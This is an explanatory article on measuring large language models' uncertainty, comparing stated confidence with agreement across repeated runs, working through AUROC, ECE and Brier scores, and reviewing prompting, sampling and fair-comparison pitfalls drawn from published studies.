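# Stated Confidence versus Self-Consistency: Which Uncertainty Measure Works on Which Reasoning Questions

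## Two ways to measure a model's uncertainty, and what makes a measure good

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation means trying to give each answer a number that tracks how likely it is to be right. Two of the many ways to get such a number need only the text that the model returns. One is to ask the model how confident it is, and the other is to run it several times on the same question and count how often the answers match.

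Henry rides 60 miles, stopping once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Suppose a model answers this school problem with 25 miles and, because the prompt also asked for its confidence, adds "90%". Its stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model reports when asked, is 0.9. Now suppose someone runs the model five times on this problem, with the usual randomness in how it picks words. Three runs end in 25, one in 40 and one in 45. The agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common answer, is 3/5, or 0.6. The number of runs is the sample budget, K, which is 5 here. Both scores are for the same answer, 25 miles, which is correct. But a user who checks every answer that scores below 0.8 would accept this one based on stated confidence and check it based on agreement.

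Papers usually write "verbalized confidence" for stated confidence, and "self-consistency" or "sample consistency" for agreement.

### Why people settle for text

A model's uncertainty can also be measured from the probabilities it computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next, but *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons not to rely on them. Many commercial models return only text. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude among the models that do not give complete access to their internals. Token probabilities also don't quite measure whether a claim is true. In Xiong and colleagues' example, every word of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" follows naturally from the words before it, but the claim is false.

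A comparison by Xiong and colleagues gives some idea of how much a user loses by working from text alone. They tested stated confidence against a score from token probabilities on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model whose token probabilities were open to researchers. On a scale of ranking quality where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence reached 0.522 and the token-probability score reached 0.605. They call the gap narrow, and it is, partly because neither score did much better than guessing.

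People use a model's confidence score to decide what to do with its answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand the patient over to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Shorinwa and colleagues list similar uses for language models: a robot that asks a person for guidance, a legal text that goes to further review, and a chatbot that declines to answer. In each case, someone picks a confidence threshold, and answers below it are handled differently.

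### Where the two scores came from

At first, researchers had to train models to state their confidence in words. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type of subtraction question right, every answer to that type carried the label 30%, even when the question was easy.

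They then tested the trained model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below a given number, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a single fixed confidence chosen to suit the training questions. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence had an error of 0.155, about the same as the fixed confidence (0.153) and worse than the token probability (0.104). So GPT-3 could learn to report a useful confidence, but how useful it was depended on the questions. Xiong and colleagues later asked five models for a percentage without training them to give one. The models mostly answered between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was well below their stated confidence.

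Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced agreement as a way to get better answers rather than to measure uncertainty. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 solutions to each question and kept the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. In one of their examples, Henry's bike trip, PaLM's single default run gave 40 miles, while two sampled runs gave the correct 25. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the text, adjusted for length, gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%.

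Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to end at the same answer, while faulty ones end at different answers. If so, the share of runs that give the most common answer should help indicate whether that answer is right. In a side study, they found that this share rose and fell with accuracy on the maths problems, and they suggested treating low agreement as a warning sign. Xiong and colleagues first tested this confidence score at length against stated confidence the following year. The hypothesis fails when a model makes the same mistake on every run, because its answers then agree perfectly but are wrong.

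### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a firm can afford to check one answer in ten. It needs a score that ranks the wrong answers lowest, whether those answers score 0.3 or 0.85. How well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. Another firm pays $1 for each check and loses $20 on each mistake it misses. Checking saves money on average when the chance of a mistake is above 5%, so this firm needs a score of 0.95 to mean a 95% chance that the answer is right. It needs good calibration, which is how closely a score matches the actual frequency of right answers. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

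Three measures are common in the literature, and six invented answers are enough to show how to calculate each one. The arithmetic is the same whether the score is stated confidence or agreement.

| Answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.9 | right |
| C | 0.9 | wrong |
| D | 0.7 | right |
| E | 0.7 | wrong |
| F | 0.5 | wrong |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

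$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

R is the set of right answers, W is the set of wrong ones, $n_R$ and $n_W$ are their sizes, and s is the score. The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. Answers A and B each tie with C and beat E and F, for 2.5 points each. Answer D loses to C, ties with E and beats F, for 1.5 points. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.72.

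AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would leave it at 0.72. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC for this reason. Models often report confidence on a distorted scale, and agreement can only change in steps of 1/K, so neither score should be read directly as a probability.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, does take the numbers at face value. It sorts the answers into M groups (bins) of similar score, compares average score with accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the form that Guo and colleagues use:

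$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the m-th bin, acc is its accuracy, conf is its average score, and n is the total number of answers. With ten bins of equal width, A, B and C fall in one bin, which has an average score of 0.9, an accuracy of 2/3 and a gap of 0.233. D and E fall in another with a gap of 0.2, and F is alone in a third with a gap of 0.5. The ECE is (3 × 0.233 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5) / 6, or about 0.27, where zero would be perfect. The average score is higher than the accuracy in all three bins, so this model is overconfident, but the ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

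The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, with the outcome y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

For the six answers, the squares are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.25. They add up to 1.66, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.277. A lower score is better. Brier (1950) introduced the measure for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting anything other than their honest estimate. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, while the version used today runs from 0 to 1.

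Is 0.277 good? A model that attaches 50% to everything earns exactly 0.25, since it misses by 0.5 every time whichever way the answer turns out. The six scores above rank the answers tolerably well and still lose to a constant that holds no information at all. The reason becomes visible when the Brier score is split into parts. If all the scores within a bin are equal, as they are here, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - a\bigr)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

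where a is the overall accuracy, here 0.5. The parts come to 0.082, 0.056 and 0.250, which give 0.277 up to rounding. The score gains something by separating better answers from worse ones, and loses more than that by overstating all of them.

We can repair that loss by replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin, so that 0.9 becomes 0.67, 0.7 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0. Guo and colleagues call this method histogram binning. The ECE drops to zero, the Brier score falls to 0.194, and the AUROC stays at 0.72 because the order has not changed. (This example uses the same six answers for the repair and the test. For a fair test, we would fit the new values on other questions with known answers.) Relabelling can't repair poor discrimination in this way, because a right and a wrong answer that both score 0.9 will also share the same new score.

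### When a low calibration error means little

A 2023 result shows how far the two qualities can diverge. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of grade-school maths problems and told it to reason step by step. It got 93.6% of them right and reported 100% confidence on every problem. All the answers therefore fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.936, so the ECE is 0.064, which looks excellent. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence scores are no better than random picking for finding the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

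The Brier score would not have revealed the problem either. Each right answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1, so the average is also 0.064, far below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. But 0.25 is easy to beat when a model is nearly always right. Brier pointed out that the best constant forecast is the frequency of the event itself. Here that is 0.936, which would have scored 0.936 × 0.064, or 0.060, slightly better than GPT-4's certainty.

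Results from the weaker GPT-3.5 show how ECE can improve while AUROC gets worse. With a plain prompt, the model solved 28% of the problems, with an ECE of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.65. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 80.3%, and its ECE improved to 0.10 but its AUROC fell to 0.55. Xiong and colleagues observe that its stated confidences were still between 80% and 100%, so ECE improved only because accuracy rose to that range. A low ECE on questions that a model nearly always answers correctly is therefore weak evidence that its confidence can help a user judge a particular answer. Brier similarly argued that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies of rain does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1.

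### Which score, for which questions, from which model

Published comparisons disagree about which measure is better. Xiong and colleagues found that on GPT-3.5, agreement across five runs had better discrimination, on average, than stated confidence from one run. Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and found that stated confidence did better on average when both scores used the same five runs. In both studies the results varied considerably between tasks, so a user needs to know which score to trust for which questions and from which model.

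Most of the evidence comes from a handful of test sets. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, each with a single number as its answer. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions whose answers depend on facts not given in the question. One example is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from mathematics and physics to law and history. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, and researchers often use only its "Diamond" subset of 198 questions.

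## Obtaining both scores from the same model

To score a model on any of these test sets, a researcher has to write a prompt that asks the model for its confidence as a number, decide how many times to run the model on each question, and write code that recognises when two answers match. Different choices give different scores for the same model and question.

### Asking with the answer or afterwards

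The simplest method is to request the answer and the confidence score in one reply. Xiong and colleagues told the model to give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, and explained that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. One of their questions was how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half that much white, and the reply was "3, 85%". This method uses only a few extra tokens, and it is clear which answer the score belongs to.

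A second pass requires another run. The user gets the answer, then shows it to the model and asks how likely it is to be right. Xiong and colleagues call this self-probing. They put the second question in a fresh chat, reasoning that people find mistakes in others' work more easily than in their own. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, also asked in a second pass, but they showed the model its reasoning along with its answer. They had the model reply with either a percentage or one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", which they converted to values between 5% and 95%. The phrases did at least as well as the percentages. Averaged over nine test sets, the Brier scores for phrases and percentages were 0.271 and 0.273 on GPT-3.5, and 0.154 and 0.181 on GPT-4.

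### Prompts that try to curb overconfidence

Besides the plain prompt and self-probing, Xiong and colleagues tested three others. The step-by-step prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it gives an answer and a confidence. The multi-step prompt goes further and asks for a confidence in each step. The score is then the product of these numbers:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

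Here $C_i$ is the confidence in step i and n is the number of steps. Five steps at 95% each give 0.77. Multiplying brings inflated numbers down, but it also penalises long solutions. A ten-step solution with 95% at every step scores 0.60, slightly less than a three-step solution with 85% at every step (0.61). The product also does not account for cases where a model makes a mistake in one step and still reaches the right answer.

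The top-K prompt asks for the K best guesses and a probability for each. Here K is the number of guesses in one reply, not the number of runs. Xiong and colleagues expected that a model that has to name alternative answers would assign a lower probability to its top answer. The averages below come from their results for GPT-3.5 on five test sets (school maths, dates, StrategyQA, law and business ethics).

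| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.7% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Step-by-step | 66.8% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Multi-step | 63.9% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Top-K | 45.3% | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The step-by-step prompt again lowered the ECE mostly by raising accuracy, whereas top-K lowered the stated confidence. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so with top-K's accuracy of 0.45 and ECE of 0.18, it was at most 0.63. (Another table in the same paper gives top-K an ECE of 0.25, which would allow an average of up to 0.70.) Both limits are well below the usual stated confidence of 80% to 100%.

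Top-K also has the best AUROC in the table, but its answers are the least accurate. The prompt forbids any explanation, and GPT-3.5 solved only 22.8% of the school maths problems with it, compared with 80.3% when it reasoned step by step. The gap between 0.65 and 0.55 is partly due to the two prompts producing different mistakes. Those made without any working may be easier to detect. Xiong and colleagues still recommend top-K because sampling several replies makes up for the lost accuracy. They found that self-probing had the most consistent advantage over the plain prompt on GPT-4, but no prompt was best on every test set and model.

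The probabilities in a top-K reply don't have to add up to 1. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter version in which they must, and which adds the candidate "None of the above" to open questions. In the paper's example, a model gives Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of the above 0.15. The extra candidate lets the model assign some probability to answers it hasn't listed. Multiple-choice questions don't need it, because their options already include the right answer. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models and found that those which weigh candidate answers against each other generally worked well, though no single method was best throughout.

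### Why the numbers bunch, and what moves them

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models favour confidence scores that are multiples of five between 80% and 100% because they copy how people express confidence in the training text. With so few different scores, many right answers get the same score as wrong ones.

Newer models' confidence scores can bunch even more. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro questions, with its long reasoning switched off. It answered 100 on more than 98% of the questions, although all four models in that part of the study got fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions right. When Kumaran offered ten labelled levels of confidence instead, Gemma 4's replies varied enough to analyse. Changing the reply scale is therefore an easy thing to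 try when a model's scores bunch this badly.

Giving the model a personality has little effect on AUROC or ECE. Xiong and colleagues began one prompt with "You are a confident GPT" and another with "You are a cautious GPT". The confident version had an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.27, while the cautious version had an AUROC of 0.59 and an ECE of 0.28.

Telling the model which numbers to give has a much larger effect. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares five versions of the same prompt. The "cautious" version tells the model that it is making important decisions and should avoid giving wrong answers with high confidence. The "very cautious" version adds that it should give low confidence to almost all of its answers. The "confident" and "very confident" versions push the other way, and the fifth is plain. On seven test sets with GPT-3.5, the very cautious wording lowered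 average stated confidence by 15 to 26 percentage points, while the cautious wording lowered it by less than 2. The confident wording also lowered it slightly on all seven sets. The very confident wording raised it by about 5 points at most, because stated confidence was already near the maximum.

Lower scores aren't necessarily better, because a uniform drop would leave the ranking of answers unchanged and make a model that is nearly always right underconfident. But on an object-counting test, the very cautious wording also improved the ranking. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, the answers that still got 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those that got 10% were right about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that the AUROC rose by 29%. This result comes from a single test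 set, which they use to introduce a method that merges the replies to all five prompts into a combined score. For anyone using just one prompt, a confidence threshold chosen under one wording won't carry over to another.

### Six ways of asking a reasoning model

Prompts like these had shown limited success with models that write short answers. A reasoning model writes out its attempts and doubts at length, so a prompt that directs attention to that text might work better. Del and colleagues tested this on three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They wrote three instructions, each requesting a score from 1 to 100. Under the plain instruction, the model rates its confidence that the final answer is correct. Under the verification instruction, it gives a score based on the quality of its reasoning, from "fatally flawed" at 1 to "airtight" at 100. Under the epistemic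 instruction, it treats the answer as fixed and rates the certainty or doubt it has expressed, for example through hedging and self-correction.

The model followed each instruction in two settings. In one, it gave the number with its answer, and in the other, it acted as a judge, reading the full reasoning and rating it in a second pass. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Instruction | When asked | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
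|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | with the answer | 0.732 | **0.772** | 0.700 |
| Verification | with the answer | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Epistemic | with the answer | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Plain | second pass | 0.704 | 0.762 | **0.718** |
| Verification | second pass | **0.738** | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Epistemic | second pass | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

STEM here means physics, health and GPQA, and the humanities are psychology, business and law. A different method scores best in each column, but most of the gaps between methods are small. Apart from the epistemic judge, which came last everywhere, the methods are within 0.011 of each other in STEM and 0.018 in the humanities. The spread in mathematics is larger, at 0.044, but a third of the mathematics average comes from 60 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students. Del and colleagues found that simpler wording helped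 substantially on those problems.

The plain instruction, given with the answer, is a sensible default. It was the best in STEM and nearly the best in mathematics, and it needs no second pass, which can use another 60,000 tokens with these models. The epistemic judge performed poorly, which suggests that hedging in a model's reasoning is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. Del and colleagues used the epistemic instruction, given with the answer, for their main comparison of stated confidence with agreement. It scored 0.038 below the plain instruction in mathematics, so that comparison probably understates how well stated confidence can work there.

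### What a stated number may reflect

All of these prompts are requests for the probability that the answer is right. Kumaran tested whether the model's reply is an estimate of that probability, using a design borrowed from experiments on rats. The model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Kumaran told it only afterwards that it could either commit to the answer, which would then go to a user, or abstain with "I don't know". If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict the choice to commit only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

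Stated confidence predicted the model's choice (its commitment) better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran tested four models without long reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When the models stated their confidence using ten labelled levels, the AUROC for commitment was higher than the AUROC for correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26. When they used numbers from 0 to 100, the median gap was 0.20. A score computed from token probabilities showed almost no gap (median 0.02). It was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labelled levels.

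The gap could also arise if the model abstains whenever its own noisy estimate of correctness is low. Stated confidence would then predict the choice to abstain well even if it contained only information about correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model committed to an answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. The test uses token probabilities as a proxy for the model's evidence about the answer, and they may not capture all of it.

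Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal state just after the answer already encoded whether the model would later abstain, before the prompt had mentioned that option. When Kumaran pushed Gemma 4's internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence, its later choices shifted. The gap between commitment and correctness also appeared in four reasoning models.

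Commitment is still related to being right, since in all eight combinations the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones. But a high number partly means that the model would stand by its answer, so if a user then asks "Are you sure?", a yes adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Sampling the answer

Agreement needs no special question, only several runs and some randomness. The usual control is temperature, a setting that changes how strongly the model favours its most likely next token. At temperature T, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

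$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so every run gives the same answer and agreement is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model's answer to a yes/no question depends on one token, with a 70% chance of "yes" at temperature 1. That chance rises to 77% at 0.7 and 89% at 0.4. The same model will therefore show more agreement on the same question at a lower temperature.

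Researchers have sampled at different temperatures. Xiong and colleagues used 0.7. Lyu and colleagues used 0.4 and list their use of a single temperature as a limitation. Del and colleagues used the developers' recommended temperatures, 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for the other two models. Agreement values from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and a user should keep the temperature fixed after choosing a threshold.

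Another way to get varied answers is to change the question. Xiong and colleagues tried paraphrasing it and adding misleading hints, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. They expected the hints not to change the model's answer when it could already answer correctly. With five runs on GPT-3.5, repeating the same prompt, which is also the least work, gave the best average AUROC, 0.730, compared with 0.696 for the hints and 0.692 for the paraphrases. The hints had a slightly lower ECE than repetition, 0.173 against 0.187.

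Next, a program has to extract the answers and compare them. "25", "25 miles" and "25.0" should all count as the same answer; if they don't, the measured agreement will be too low. The easiest remedy is to specify the format in the prompt. Del and colleagues told the models to end with one line for the answer and one for the confidence, and discarded runs that didn't comply. They lost fewer than 1% of questions this way.

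Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning. Wang and Zhang describe a common approach, which uses a second, smaller model to check whether one answer implies another. Answers that imply each other go into the same group, and agreement is the share of runs in the largest group. This method can wrongly group answers that sound alike but differ in a crucial detail, such as a date.

The user also has to decide which answer to score. Lyu and colleagues score the most common answer. Xiong and colleagues' formula gives the share of runs that match a particular answer, which may be a minority one. If three of ten runs give the displayed answer and six give another, the displayed answer scores 0.3.

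### Three formulas for agreement

Suppose ten runs on the problem of Henry's bike trip split 6–3–1: six end in 25 miles, three in 40 and one in 45. As a formula, agreement is

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \bar{a}] = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

where $a_i$ is the answer from run i and $\bar{a}$ is the most common answer. This ignores how the other four runs are distributed. Lyu and colleagues therefore tested two alternatives. One uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

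$$\text{Entropy-based consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \log p_j}{\log m}$$

Here m is the number of different answers and $p_j$ is the share of runs that gave answer j. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.898. The largest possible value for three answers is log 3, or 1.099, so the score is 1 − 0.898/1.099, or 0.18. If all runs agree, log m is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the program has to set the score to 1.

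The other alternative is the first-minus-second distance, which subtracts the share of the second most common answer from the share of the most common one. Here it is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. It is meant for cases where a model's answers are split mainly between two options. The next table compares the three formulas on different splits.

| Split of ten runs | Agreement | Entropy-based | First minus second |
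|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 6–3–1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Four runs that give the same rival answer are a more serious warning than four spread across several answers, and only the two alternatives reflect the difference. However, the entropy-based score can change sharply when a single run changes. If one of the four dissenting runs in the 6–4 split switches to a third answer, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.18.

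Lyu and colleagues compared the formulas by Brier score, using 40 runs per question. Agreement was best for most of the open models and for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code (0.151, against 0.159 for first-minus-second and 0.175 for entropy). On GPT-3.5, entropy (0.205) and first-minus-second (0.207) beat agreement (0.221). On GPT-4, all three scored between 0.114 and 0.119. Lyu and colleagues suggest first-minus-second as a safe default, and speculate that training with human feedback explains why the GPT models differ.

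The Brier score also depends on the size of the numbers a formula produces, and the two alternatives usually produce lower numbers than agreement. Lower numbers help when a model's wrong answers agree too often, even if the ranking is no better. Yes/no questions have only two possible answers, so all three formulas rank them in the same order and must have the same AUROC. Yet Codex's Brier score on StrategyQA was 0.213 with agreement and 0.353 with entropy. For yes/no questions, the choice of formula affects only calibration, and someone who just needs a ranking can use plain agreement.

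### Both scores from one set of runs

If the prompt asks for a confidence every time, the same runs supply both scores. Del and colleagues average the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer:

$$\text{Stated confidence} = \frac{1}{|\{i : a_i = \bar{a}\}|} \sum_{i:\, a_i = \bar{a}} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in run i. Suppose the six runs that ended in 25 miles came with 90, 95, 90, 100, 90 and 95. The stated confidence is then 0.93, and the agreement is still 0.6. Averaging also helps with bunching, because the average of several replies can fall between the multiples of five.

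### How many runs, and how long

With few runs, agreement is a rough estimate. If a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time, the share of runs with that answer has a standard error of 0.22 for five runs, 0.11 for 20 and 0.08 for 40. Very small samples also make agreement look too high. If a model's answers split 60/30/10 in the long run, agreement between two runs is either 0.5 or 1 and averages 0.73 rather than 0.6.

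Lyu and colleagues varied the number of runs on GPT-3.5. On three of the four test sets, the Brier score improved sharply at first and usually levelled off after 15 to 20 runs. They call 3 to 5 runs a good choice for a limited budget. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 runs on GPT-3.5 and also saw the AUROC rise and then flatten, though the best number of runs for ECE varied between test sets. Del and colleagues stopped at eight runs, when agreement was still improving. Its average AUROC in mathematics was 0.71 with two runs, 0.76 with five and 0.79 with eight. More runs only reduce the noise in the estimate, so they can't expose an error that the model repeats on every run.

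The cost grows in proportion to the number of runs. Lyu and colleagues paid $0.61 to $0.99 per question for 200 GPT-4 runs, 40 with each of five prompts, at prices from late 2023 and early 2024. At that rate, five runs cost about 2 cents and 40 runs cost 12 to 20 cents.

For a reasoning model, the length of each run matters as much as the number of runs. Lyu and colleagues capped each run at 1,000 tokens, so 40 runs used at most 40,000. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for a single run. One run of that length gives no measure of agreement, while the same number of tokens would be enough for dozens of short runs.

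Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same number of tokens, agreement was a markedly weaker measure of uncertainty with long reasoning than with short, while stated confidence remained a strong one. Someone who relies on agreement alone therefore gets more from several short runs. When a question needs long reasoning to get a good answer, stated confidence adds very few tokens to the first run, whereas agreement requires at least one more run.

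## Comparing the two scores fairly on a set of questions

To find out which score works better on their own questions, a reader needs a few hundred of them with known answers and several runs of a prompt that asks for both an answer and a confidence. The rest is arithmetic, but careless choices in the calculation can make the worse score look better.

### Grade the same answer with both scores

Sampling can change the answer as well as the confidence, as it did for PaLM on Henry's bike trip. If stated confidence comes from the default run and agreement from the samples, stated confidence may describe a wrong answer and agreement a right one. These invented results for 100 questions show how much that can matter:

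| Questions | Default run | Majority of five runs | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 20 | wrong | right | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.95 | 0.6 |

When each score is tested on its own answers, stated confidence has a higher AUROC than agreement (0.75 against 0.63). If both are tested on the majority answers and the stated confidences stay the same, the AUROC of stated confidence falls to 0.38, below that of agreement. This happens because voting corrects the 20 mistakes that had low stated confidence, so those low scores now belong to correct answers.

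Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require both scores and the right-or-wrong label to refer to the same answer. Del and colleagues meet this requirement by averaging the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer.

Both scores must also cover the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared them for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and 50 AIME problems, but could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the GPQA questions and 3 of the AIME problems. On GPQA, stated confidence had a lower average error rate than agreement when a user accepts answers in order of confidence (0.30 against 0.44). But the 0.30 covers only those 39 questions, which the paper calls a favourable subset, while the 0.44 covers all 50. A fair comparison either keeps only the questions with both scores and reports how many it dropped, or gives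 every missing confidence the lowest score.

### Spend the same on both scores

Agreement needs at least two runs, so researchers, including Xiong and colleagues, have often compared it with a single stated confidence. Using the same number of runs for both measures can change which one scores higher. In Del and colleagues' mathematics results, one stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.761 for agreement over five runs. With five runs, stated confidence reached 0.797. Its advantage over agreement is uncertain, however, because the two five-run averages have standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.026.

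Comparing one run with five can still show whether four more runs are worth the extra compute, but not which method makes better use of the same runs.

The number of runs only roughly measures the resources a method uses. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) considered queries, tokens and money as measures, and recommended tokens. They studied accuracy rather than uncertainty, and found that several elaborate reasoning strategies lost their apparent advantage once simple majority voting could use as many tokens.

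When answers are short, the same number of runs can use quite different numbers of tokens. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé at Amazon asked models to label short texts, for example as positive or negative. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, four runs to measure agreement used 4 times as many tokens as one run that gave only a label, while four runs that also asked for a confidence used about 7 times as many. With reasoning switched on, the multiples were about 4 and 5, because the confidence request was a smaller part of the text.

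### Count agreement without the answer key

Agreement is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer. If a program counts the runs that match the correct answer, it computes the model's success rate on that question instead. On a test set, the success rate predicts almost perfectly whether the majority answer is right, but users can't know it for a new question. Ding found GPQA questions on which all 50 runs gave the same wrong option, so agreement was 1 and the success rate was 0.

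This mistake explains a result in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli reports that ten-run self-consistency reached an AUROC of 0.999 on trivia questions with Google's small Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence from a single run. But the ten-run score counts correct responses. Cacioli explains the 0.999 by noting that when the model always gets a question right, any given attempt is almost always right, but this would be true of any model's success rate. Cacioli also says the training targets, which use the same count, come from the model's own samples rather than an external source of correct answers, but counting correct responses requires an answer key.

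How well would real agreement have done? In ten runs on each of 2,000 training questions, Gemma was right every time on 963 and wrong every time on 729. Suppose that a share r of those 729 are repeated errors, meaning that the model gave the same wrong answer on every run. Each repeated error has an agreement of 1 and ties with all 963 right answers, while the other wrong answers score lower. For these two groups, the AUROC is therefore

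$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{r}{2}$$

If half of the 729 are repeated errors, the score is 0.75, and if all of them are, it is 0.5. The published 0.999 is compatible with any of these values, so it is not evidence that agreement beats stated confidence.

### Decide what a tie is worth

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. It stated exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. Agreement across four runs is even coarser, since on a two-way choice it can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With so many ties, the rule for handling them can determine which measure scores better.

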